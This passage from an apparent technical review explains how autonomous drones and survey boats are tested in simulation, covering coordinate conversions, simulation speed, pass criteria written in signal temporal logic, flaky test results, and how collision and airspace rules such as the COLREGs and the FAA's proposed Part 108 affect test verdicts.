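A drone 80 m above the origin has a height of 8,000 in CARLA and −80 in AirSim. Omitting the minus sign in AirSim would place the drone 80 m below the origin.

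Orientation is harder to get right. The forward and right axes point the same way in both systems, so a right turn should stay a right turn. As printed in the paper, however, the conversion reverses the sign of a turn about the vertical axis, which would make it a left turn. The software itself may be correct, since a simulated drone landed on a moving vehicle with an error of less than half a metre, but other developers could easily copy the mistake from the paper.

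Zeng and colleagues cite delays of 1 to 5 milliseconds per frame for passing data between separate simulators, and the delay grows with the number of sensors. Inside CARLA-Air, a request for a vehicle's state takes less than half a millisecond. A tester who wants to study slow radio messages can then add a chosen delay without the simulator adding an unknown one.

AirSim also allows only one type of vehicle per session, a limit that two other projects address. *AirSimAG* (2026) gives each vehicle its own programming interface. *HERCULES* (2026) runs drones and ground robots on one clock, which required a fix to keep the clock from interrupting the rotation of simulated laser scanners. All three successors to AirSim combine aerial and ground vehicles, so a test with a drone and a survey boat would still need another connection.

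Wu and colleagues found only small clock offsets in AURORA's joined simulators, but they note that good synchronisation doesn't by itself guarantee the requested behaviour.

### Thirty minutes, thousands of times

The simulators differ in how easily a team can change conditions during a run and how well they cope with long missions.

| Simulator | Conditions a team can set | How to change them | Main limit for long missions |
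|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot's simulator | Wind, satellite faults, tide, air traffic | Parameters, including during a run | Very fast runs can cause false failures |
| PX4 with Gazebo | Wind | Extra code during a run in Gazebo Classic | Wind had no effect for some users of the new version |
| CARLA-Air | Road traffic, pedestrians, weather | Commands to CARLA or AirSim | About 20 frames per second |
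| X-Plane | Layered wind, gusts, turbulence | A programming interface | Needs wind details that OpenSCENARIO doesn't provide |
| Parrot Sphinx | Wind formulas, preset gusts | Commands during a run | Made for Parrot drones |
| VRX (older version) | Wind on each listed object | A settings file | Objects missing from the list feel no wind |

Zeng and colleagues confirmed that 14 weather settings in CARLA-Air appeared consistently in images from the ground and the air, partly by checking the brightness of the drone's images. This doesn't show whether the wind pushes the drone, which needs a separate check.

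CARLA-Air's speed also depends mainly on camera images. It produced about 20 frames per second with three cars, two pedestrians, a drone and eight sensors. If each frame represents a twentieth of a second, the simulation runs in real time, so one computer would need the full 5,000 hours for the logical canyon scenario.

Simulators that don't render detailed images can run much faster. ArduPilot's source file lists speeds of up to ten times real time, which would reduce the total to 500 hours. A team could test the wind, outage and closure this way, then repeat only the most interesting runs with cameras. Running simulations in parallel would shorten the wait further. Nvidia's Isaac Lab runs many simulations at once on graphics processors to train robots, and CARLA-Air's developers hope to offer something similar.

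But running a simulation faster than real time can itself cause failures. According to ArduPilot, the ground-control software may be unable to keep up with the messages at high simulation speeds. The simulated drone then behaves as if it had lost contact and starts an emergency procedure. Someone who looks only at whether the test passed or failed might blame the wind. Rerunning each failed test at normal speed would catch this mistake.

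Simulators also have to stay stable during long runs. In a three-hour test that repeatedly removed and replaced vehicles, CARLA-Air did not crash and its memory use barely grew, which is encouraging for a 30-minute search. But it has to restart to change maps, and its developers have not yet formally tested it with more than two drones at once.

Repeating a run exactly is harder than keeping it going. Random gusts need the same *seed*, the starting number for the random sequence, and the programs must perform their calculations in the same order. In the March 2026 version of CARLA-Air, the drone's physics ran separately at about 1,000 steps per second, and Zeng and colleagues listed better synchronisation of the two physics engines as future work. Two runs could therefore have matching camera timestamps but slightly different flights.

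The computer's speed can also affect the result. The Phoenix's control software was supposed to make a decision every 100 milliseconds, but on the failed flight it took longer than that in 74 of 4,455 cycles. The study didn't establish that these delays caused the failure. On a busier computer, the same scenario might have produced more delays and a different flight.

Settings left over from an earlier run can cause similar confusion, because ArduPilot keeps changed parameters after a restart. If a canyon run stopped at 15:00, in the middle of the outage, the next run could begin without satellite positioning. The test script should reset every parameter before launch and save the full list with the trace, so that the team can tell a navigation failure from a leftover outage.

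## Whether a mission's pass criteria can be written down

A simulator that reproduced the canyon's wind and satellite outage perfectly would still produce only a trace of the run, and someone would have to decide whether the drone behaved correctly. Testers call the difficulty of making this judgement the *oracle problem*. For many systems, nobody can state the right behaviour in advance, so there is nothing to compare a run with. AutonomyLens, by Agrawal and colleagues, lists the lack of support for defining test oracles among the weaknesses of current simulators.

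The two simplest pass criteria don't work for the canyon search. If the drone only has to avoid crashing, it could pass by hovering above its launch site for 30 minutes. Requiring it to follow the planned path is too strict, because it may be right to abandon its search.

Suppose the wind rises to 14 m/s, the top of the range in the logical scenario, and blows from the direction of the launch site, 900 m away. The drone's top airspeed is 15 m/s, so it can fly home at only 1 m/s over the ground, which takes 15 minutes. In the launch wind of 4 m/s, the same trip would take 82 seconds. A drone that turns back at 13:00 lands at 28:00 with much of the canyon unsearched. If it finished the search first, it could not be home by 30:00.

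A criterion that accepted every early return would pass a drone that gave up at the first gust. The tester could instead compare the time remaining, *t*, with the time needed to get home, and accept an early return if

*t* ≤ *d* / (15 − *w*) + 3 minutes

where *d* is the distance home and *w* is the headwind. At 13:00, 17 minutes remain. In a 14 m/s headwind the right-hand side is 18 minutes, so the drone was right to turn back. In an 11 m/s headwind it is only 6 minutes 45 seconds, so the drone should have kept searching.

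The formula works because its author thought of headwinds. Under the same formula, a drone that turned back because its camera had fogged up would fail, and the three-minute buffer is a matter of judgement. Testers have four main ways to judge a run: checking for a crash, checking specified requirements, comparing the run with related ones, or asking people.

### Crashes and near misses

A crash check is useful for automatic searches because it doesn't require knowing the right manoeuvre. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* describes software that looks for encounters in which the ship under test hits at least one other vessel. A known weakness of the ship's simplified collision-avoidance system is that it can't take account of several threatening vessels at once, so it deals with them in order of priority. The search software doesn't need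 a model of how a good navigator would pass three ships, because any collision counts as a failure.

But a crash check would pass a ship that missed another vessel by a metre, or one that avoided a collision only because the other vessel got out of the way. Requiring a minimum distance catches more of these cases. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* counts a test as critical if the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle.

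Distance also shows how close a test came to causing a failure. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how close a drone would come to any obstacle, given the obstacles' positions, and then simulated only the most promising layouts. On average, 42 per cent of the selected tests were critical, compared with about 10 per cent of the randomly generated ones.

### Temporal logic and the robustness margin

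Engineers can measure other requirements in a similar way with *signal temporal logic*, a form of temporal logic for quantities that vary over time. As in SCSL, **G** means "always" and **F** means "eventually". Numbers in square brackets limit either one to a period, here in seconds. The helicopter enters the canyon at 18:00, so the separation requirement is

**G**[1080, 1800] (distance ≥ 150 m)

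As in AURORA, the robustness margin is the smallest distance during that period minus 150 m, so a closest approach of 120 m gives −30 m. For "eventually", the software takes the largest value instead of the smallest, since one success is enough. The combined margin of two requirements is the smaller of their margins if both must hold, and the larger if either is enough.

A small change to the formula can reverse the verdict. Suppose the drone comes within 120 m of the helicopter but always gets back to at least 165 m within a minute. It fails the requirement above by 30 m, but it passes

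**G** **F**[0, 60] (distance ≥ 150 m)

with a margin of at least 15 m, because this version gives the drone 60 seconds to restore the separation. Both formulas are exact, and only someone who knows what the helicopter crew needs can choose between them.

The margin also doesn't measure duration. A drone that spends one second at 120 m gets the same −30 as one that stays there for ten minutes. A team that cares about the difference has to add a limit on the total time spent too close.

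Leaving out a requirement can matter even more. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, 11 language models flew six routine missions in simulation, one of which included a required hold. Eight models passed at least 90 per cent of their trials on ArduPilot, and seven did so on PX4, when the hold was left out of the scoring. Including it reduced those numbers to one and three. Exact notation doesn't prevent such omissions, as SCSL's passing verdict for a dead rover showed.

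Testers can take some requirements from the system's design. SaFUZZ, the tool in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, builds its oracles from a *state machine*, a model of which flight modes may follow one another. These checks exposed inconsistent responses to mode-change commands and unclear requirements. But testers can't use a model of permitted mode changes to check whether the drone searched the right part of the canyon.

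In a field trial, the measurements are uncertain too. If a tracker puts the helicopter 160 m away but could be wrong by 15 m, the margin lies between −5 and +25 m, and the run is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) calculate intervals like this for vessels in *Staying on Spec*. They measured real disturbances, added them to a simulation, and used the simulated paths to estimate where another vessel could be in the next few seconds. Their software finds the lowest and highest margins over all those positions. In trials with small test vessels in waves, it monitored the rules more robustly than ordinary signal temporal logic.

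### What DroneReqValidator checked

*A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes DroneReqValidator, an early attempt to automate pass/fail decisions for whole drone missions. Until then, testers often watched a simulated flight to decide whether it had passed.

The team first searched six collections of accident reports, each covering from 30 to more than 90 incidents, and sorted the contributing factors into six groups.

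| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Location and terrain | A drone hit a construction crane |
| Radio links | A drone lost contact with its remote pilot |
| Satellite positioning | Poor GPS led to a crash |
| Weather and light | High wind blew a drone off course |
| Human operation | A pilot overrode airspace warnings and hit a hot-air balloon |
| Sensors and hardware | A motor failed |

In DroneReqValidator, a tester chooses the place, the weather and the drones, then sets properties that must hold throughout the mission. The team used it to prepare two real deployments. At an airbase, six drones had to stay 10 m apart and keep out of no-fly zones such as the runway. In a public search-and-rescue demonstration at a beach, four drones had to avoid a no-fly zone, land on solid ground and drift by less than 10 per cent in winds of 23 mph or more.

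The beach flight passed in a simulated wind of about 23 mph (10 m/s) but failed at 30 mph (13 m/s) because the drone blew into the lake. An airbase flight failed because it crossed a temporary no-fly zone. The researchers deliberately included tests they expected to fail, so these results show that the monitors raise alarms but not that they find unknown faults.

None of the properties listed for the beach requires the drones to look for anyone. A drone that never took off would satisfy them all, just as it could have passed the first version of the canyon's oracle. The prototype also couldn't simulate satellite, radio or hardware faults, although the accident reports had pointed to all three.

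Later systems from the same group changed both the method and the aim. In AutoSimTest, Duvvuru and colleagues had a language model propose the properties along with the rest of the scenario. AutonomyLens is meant to produce a growing body of evidence instead of a pass/fail label, although DroneReqValidator was already designed to explain how, where and why a test had failed. Agrawal and colleagues also want a rule for when the evidence is strong enough to stop testing, which amounts to a pass criterion for a series of runs.

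### When the margins conflict

A drone may be able to meet one of a mission's requirements only by breaking another. Suppose the canyon drone must stay at least 150 m from the helicopter, search at least 80 per cent of the canyon floor and land with at least 20 per cent of its battery left. The table gives invented results for three ways of dealing with the helicopter, with the margins in brackets.

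| What the drone does | Closest approach | Canyon searched | Battery at landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detours around the helicopter | 170 m (+20) | 83% (+3) | 17% (−3) |
| Cuts the search short | 170 m (+20) | 71% (−9) | 22% (+2) |
| Flies straight past | 120 m (−30) | 84% (+4) | 23% (+3) |

Each flight fails one requirement. If the software takes the smallest margin from each row, the results are −3, −9 and −30, so the detour looks best. But these margins are in different units, metres and percentage points. If the tester measured distance in kilometres, the −30 would become −0.03, and flying straight past the helicopter would look best.

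Dietrich and colleagues avoid mixed units by dividing each margin by the vessel's maximum speed, acceleration or turning rate, which converts the margins to seconds. For the canyon drone, a shortfall of 30 m at 15 m/s is 2 seconds. If the battery loses 80 percentage points in 30 minutes, a shortfall of 3 points is about 68 seconds. If the drone searches 80 per cent of the canyon in the same time, a shortfall of 9 points is about 200 seconds. The flight that endangered the helicopter's crew has by far the smallest violation, so the same shortfall in seconds isn't equally serious for every requirement.

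Ranking the criteria by priority works better here. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) arranges rules for ships in a *rulebook*, in which some rules outrank others and three share a rank. A canyon team might put separation first, the battery reserve second and coverage last. The flight that cut the search short would then rank best of the three.

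Whether that flight should pass depends on whether any drone could have met all three requirements. The team can search for such a flight in the simulator. If they find one, the drone chose poorly and should fail. If a thorough search finds none, the scenario may be impossible, and the team should change it before blaming the drone.

### Comparing related runs

Sometimes a tester doesn't know the right result but knows how two results should be related. *Metamorphic testing* checks that relation. If a team moves the canyon and everything in it 10 km east, the drone's path should also move 10 km east and otherwise stay the same. If the path changes shape, something is wrong, even though nobody has defined the correct path.

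In *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022), Adigun applied metamorphic testing to simulated drones avoiding obstacles in Gazebo, using one relation for a single drone and another for several. The comparisons exposed weaknesses in both the avoidance algorithm and its implementation. Lindvall and colleagues had earlier varied the geometry and surroundings of drone flights and found collisions and perception failures, according to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025).

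Good relations are harder to find for a whole mission. For example, "a stronger wind leaves less charge in the battery" can fail because a drone that rightly abandons its search in a strong wind and lands after 15 minutes may have more charge left than one that searches for 30 minutes in a weaker wind.

Even rotating a scene can change a drone's behaviour. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* trained a neural network on one flight path, and rotated and shifted other missions to match it. The paper found limits to how well the network's predictions transferred to missions with different kinds of path. It notes that a drone's reaction to the same obstacles can depend on its speed, heading, controller state and the earlier legs of the mission. All of these could differ after 20 minutes in the canyon.

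A relation can also hold when both runs are wrong. For example, a drone that ignores the helicopter in one run will also ignore it when the scenario is moved 10 km east.

### Human judgement

People can recognise a risky flight without having a formula for it. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, tested this on 731 simulated drone flights around obstacles. Three of the researchers independently labelled every flight, and they took the majority label. Under their guidelines, a flight was unsafe if the drone came within 1 m of an obstacle, or within 1 to 3 m on a path with a high risk of collision.

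| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Flights closer than 1.5 m | 42 | 199 |
| Flights the majority called unsafe | 25 | 138 |
| Majority disagreed with the 1.5 m rule | 9% | 12% |
| Labellers disagreed with one another | 10.5% | 6.5% |

In most disagreements with the 1.5 m rule, the flight came closer than 1.5 m but looked safe to the labellers, which suggests that the rule is too strict for some paths. But in the first set, the labellers disagreed with one another about as often as the majority disagreed with the rule, so their verdicts aren't a perfect standard either.

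The labellers also noted hesitation in 59 of the 731 flights, where the drone moved erratically at some point but stayed safe. A distance check would count these flights as ordinary passes, although a developer would probably want to look at them.

The main drawback is the labour. If three people each labelled all 10,000 runs of the logical canyon scenario, at one minute per label, they would need 500 hours in total. It makes more sense for people to label a sample and use the disagreements to correct the automatic checks.

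*HIFuzz* combines alerts from the flight controller, a comparison between the flight log and an ideal mission, and feedback that people send through an app. The comparison alone could penalise a drone for returning early with good reason, but a person could recognise that the return was correct.

### The same test, different verdicts

Testers call a test *flaky* when the same scenario can pass in one run and fail in the next. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites figures from Amini and colleagues for several driving simulations. "Soft" flakiness, which usually means that measurements change between runs, affected 4 to 68 per cent of the generated tests. "Hard" flakiness, which usually means that the verdict changes, reached 74 per cent in some set-ups.

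Other studies found less flakiness. Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). *SimFusion* reports no substantial flakiness in preliminary experiments with driving simulators. A team therefore has to measure flakiness in its own set-up.

Simulated drones can also act differently when a mission is repeated. *AeroBelief* (2026) repeated simulated missions in the same eight worlds. The drone's actions differed between two runs in 25 of 48 conditions with one control method and in 14 with another.

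One cause is the order in which programs exchange messages. Many robots use ROS 2, a framework in which separate programs run at the same time and send one another data. On a busy computer, a position reading may arrive just after a steering decision instead of just before it. *RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by running all the programs in a single process and advancing the simulated clock only when every pending task has finished. In a test with tasks that paused for random times of up to 20 milliseconds, all 600 runs, 100 on each of six processors, ended in exactly the same state.

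In *One Behavior, Out of Order*, Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026) instead have each component read its inputs and write its outputs at fixed times, so the computer's speed no longer affects the result. Their simulator saves time by running independent parts in parallel.

The physics software can also cause differences. *GPUSimBench* (2026) compares simulators that run many copies of a test at once on graphics processors. Isaac Lab gave the same overall results in repeated runs, although the copies within each run diverged. MuJoCo Warp varied both within and between runs, while Genesis showed neither kind of variation.

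Exact repetition makes a failure easier to study, but it can hide faults that depend on timing. The *HIFuzz* team's drones had a take-off fault that appeared about once in every seven real take-offs and never in the simulator. At that rate, a crew flying outdoors would need 20 take-offs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Sagmeister and colleagues let testers delay messages by a chosen amount, so a team can vary the timing and still repeat each run exactly.

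If the outcome still varies, the verdict should be a success rate with a range. Astu and colleagues ran each of five drone missions ten times, using programs written by a language model. Their system completed 44 of the 50 runs, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 76 to 94 per cent for the success rate. It completed six of the ten radio-tower inspections, for which the same calculation gives 31 to 83 per cent.

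A single trial can therefore mislead. In *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, the language model Gemini 3 Flash had an average success rate of 54.2 per cent over five experiments, with a standard deviation of 17.9 percentage points. If the canyon drone had to succeed in at least 95 per cent of runs, a team would need 59 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it met that requirement (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Those runs would take about 30 hours of simulated flight for one concrete scenario.

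When the verdict changes between runs, the margins help explain why. If they vary from −2 to +3 m, the drone is probably behaving in much the same way each time, close to the limit, but if they vary from −100 to +200 m, it may be choosing a different route. Khatiri and colleagues describe drones that took different paths around the same obstacles in different runs.

Comparing simulators can also help. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that gives more weight to tests on which two simulators agree. In the canyon, though, two simulators could agree because both leave out the eddies behind the ridge.

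Valle and colleagues make failures easier to reproduce by shortening the test. Their software removes part of a failing scenario, reruns the rest several times, and uses statistics to check whether the same kind of failure still occurs. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. A canyon team could remove the hiker or the closure. If the failure disappeared only when they cut the first 12 minutes, it probably depended on something that built up during the flight, such as battery drain.

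### Closing half the canyon

An oracle for a changing rule needs to know where the rule applies, when it starts and ends, and how long vehicles have to comply. The canyon's northern half stays closed from 20:00 until the mission ends, and drones already inside have 60 seconds to leave. The canyon check in SCSL starts at 21:00, or 1,260 seconds. In signal temporal logic, it is

**G**[1260, 1800] (drone outside the northern half)

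This would pass a drone that was in the southern half at 20:00, entered the closed area at 20:20 and left at 20:50. The allowance is for leaving, so the oracle needs a second requirement that any drone outside the area after 20:00 stays outside:

**G**[1200, 1800] (outside → **G** outside)

The arrow means "if … then". Together, the two formulas give these verdicts:

| What the drone does | Verdict |
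|---|---|
| Starts inside and leaves at 20:45 | Pass, with 15 seconds to spare |
| Starts inside and leaves at 21:10 | Fail, by 10 seconds |
| Starts outside, enters at 20:20 and leaves at 20:50 | Fail |
| Starts inside, leaves at 20:45 and returns at 25:00 | Fail |
| Stays in the southern half throughout | Pass, but the run didn't test leaving |

The last case is a silent failure, like those in AURORA. DroneReqValidator's airbase test was simpler. It included a temporary no-fly zone, but the published configuration gives no start or end time for it.

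The team also has to decide when the 60 seconds begin. If a ridge blocks the radio link, the drone might not receive the closure notice until 20:25. Leaving at 21:10 would then break the airspace rule, even though the drone left only 45 seconds after receiving the notice. The mission should fail, but the software that responds to closures should pass. To reach both verdicts, the trace must record when the rule took effect and when the drone received the notice.

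Some drones can't leave within the minute they are given. In the 11 m/s headwind, a drone 400 m inside the area needs 100 seconds. Failing it for flying slowly would miss the mistake, which was either going that far in or giving so little notice. If the helicopter is hovering at the boundary, the drone may also have to choose between leaving on time and keeping 150 m away, and the oracle again needs the order of priority to judge that choice.

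### Good seamanship

Much of the wording of the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) relies on a navigator's judgement. The rules require ships to travel at a "safe speed" and to avoid collisions by acting in "ample time" and with regard for "good seamanship". *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that the drafters wrote them for human seafarers, before autonomous vessels existed.

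A safe speed depends on factors such as visibility, traffic and how quickly the ship can stop. A single speed limit would be easy to check but wrong in many conditions. "Good seamanship" is even harder to turn into a pass criterion, because it covers precautions that nobody has listed.

*COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a simulated vessel that usually passed behind ships crossing from its right, as the rules prefer. When the other ship approached at more than 45 degrees, the vessel crossed in front instead, although with a good margin. The paper considers this sensible because it avoided a sharp turn, and notes that the instruction to "keep well clear" is ambiguous in such cases. The vessel would fail a test that required it to pass behind but pass one that checked only distance.

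Researchers have had more success with the rules that describe geometry. Dietrich and colleagues treat another ship as *head-on* if it approaches from within 10 degrees of straight ahead, and as *crossing* if it approaches from between 10 and 112.5 degrees to the right. They also specify which way the other ship must be pointing, and check whether the two ships could collide soon.

The 112.5 degrees comes from the regulations, which define a ship as overtaking if it approaches from more than that angle off the other ship's bow. The 10 degrees is an interpretation, because the regulations give no angle for "nearly reciprocal" courses. Both ships must turn right in a head-on encounter, but only one must give way when they cross, so a ship could pass or fail depending on whether the other vessel approached from 9 or 11 degrees.

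The formulas also need to specify how long a situation must last. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses them to search for situations in which a ship's planner breaks the rules. An encounter has to persist for a set time before the ship must respond, so that a momentary alignment doesn't trigger a turn. Dietrich and colleagues require an encounter to persist from 1.0 to 2.5 seconds into the future, which suits their vessels of 1 and 2.6 m but would be far too short for a container ship.

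*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* adds a formal emergency rule for cases where the ordinary rules aren't enough. But its rulebook leaves out one regulation. Like the formulas of Dietrich and colleagues, it covers encounters between two power-driven vessels on the open sea.

The survey boat in the harbour falls outside those limits because it meets fishing boats. Under the regulations, a vessel whose survey work restricts its ability to manoeuvre has priority over a fishing boat, while an ordinary power-driven vessel must keep out of the fishing boat's way. The team must settle the survey boat's legal status before deciding which vessel should have turned. When three vessels meet, applying the rules to each pair can produce conflicting instructions.

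Software can check distances, turns and timing, acting as a partial oracle that leaves unclear cases to experienced navigators. Teams can also choose numbers to stand in for good seamanship, such as a minimum turn of 30 degrees. But a ship that passes has met the team's interpretation of good seamanship, which a court or maritime authority might not share.

### When the law changes

The rules for autonomous vessels are still changing. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships. Its use has been voluntary since 1 July 2026, and the agency plans a mandatory version for 2032. Experience with the voluntary code could change the text before then. A survey boat that passes a test based on the 2026 code may therefore need a new test later, even if neither the boat nor the harbour has changed.

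In the United States, drone developers are waiting for Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the proposed rules on 7 August 2025. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 10 July 2026 and was still under review on 3 December. The law requires the FAA to issue it by 7 December.

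The proposal's most contested provision for the canyon is its right-of-way rule. Small drones must currently yield to crewed aircraft. Under the proposed rule, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would have to yield to a Part 108 drone in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, those in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and flights over the most densely populated areas.

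In January 2026, the FAA reopened public comments on this provision and on the equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. In *The Great Drone Debate*, Daleo (2026) also describes a conflict between the rule's promise and safety fears.

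Suppose the canyon drone holds its course and the helicopter comes within 120 m. The robustness margin is −30 m under both the current rules and the proposal. Under the current rules, the drone should have given way, but under the proposal the helicopter might have had to, if it wasn't broadcasting its position and none of the exceptions applied. The result of a right-of-way test could change while the result of a safe-separation test stayed the same, so the team should keep them as two requirements.

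Further changes are likely even after the final rule appears. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call it a starting point. Teams can prepare by storing each rule separately from the scenario, with its version, its area and the dates on which it applies. When a rule changes, they can judge old traces again without repeating the flights, as long as those traces contain the necessary information. If a trace doesn't record whether the helicopter was broadcasting its position, for example, teams can't tell which aircraft had to give way. Teams also need new runs if developers change the drone's software to follow the new rule.
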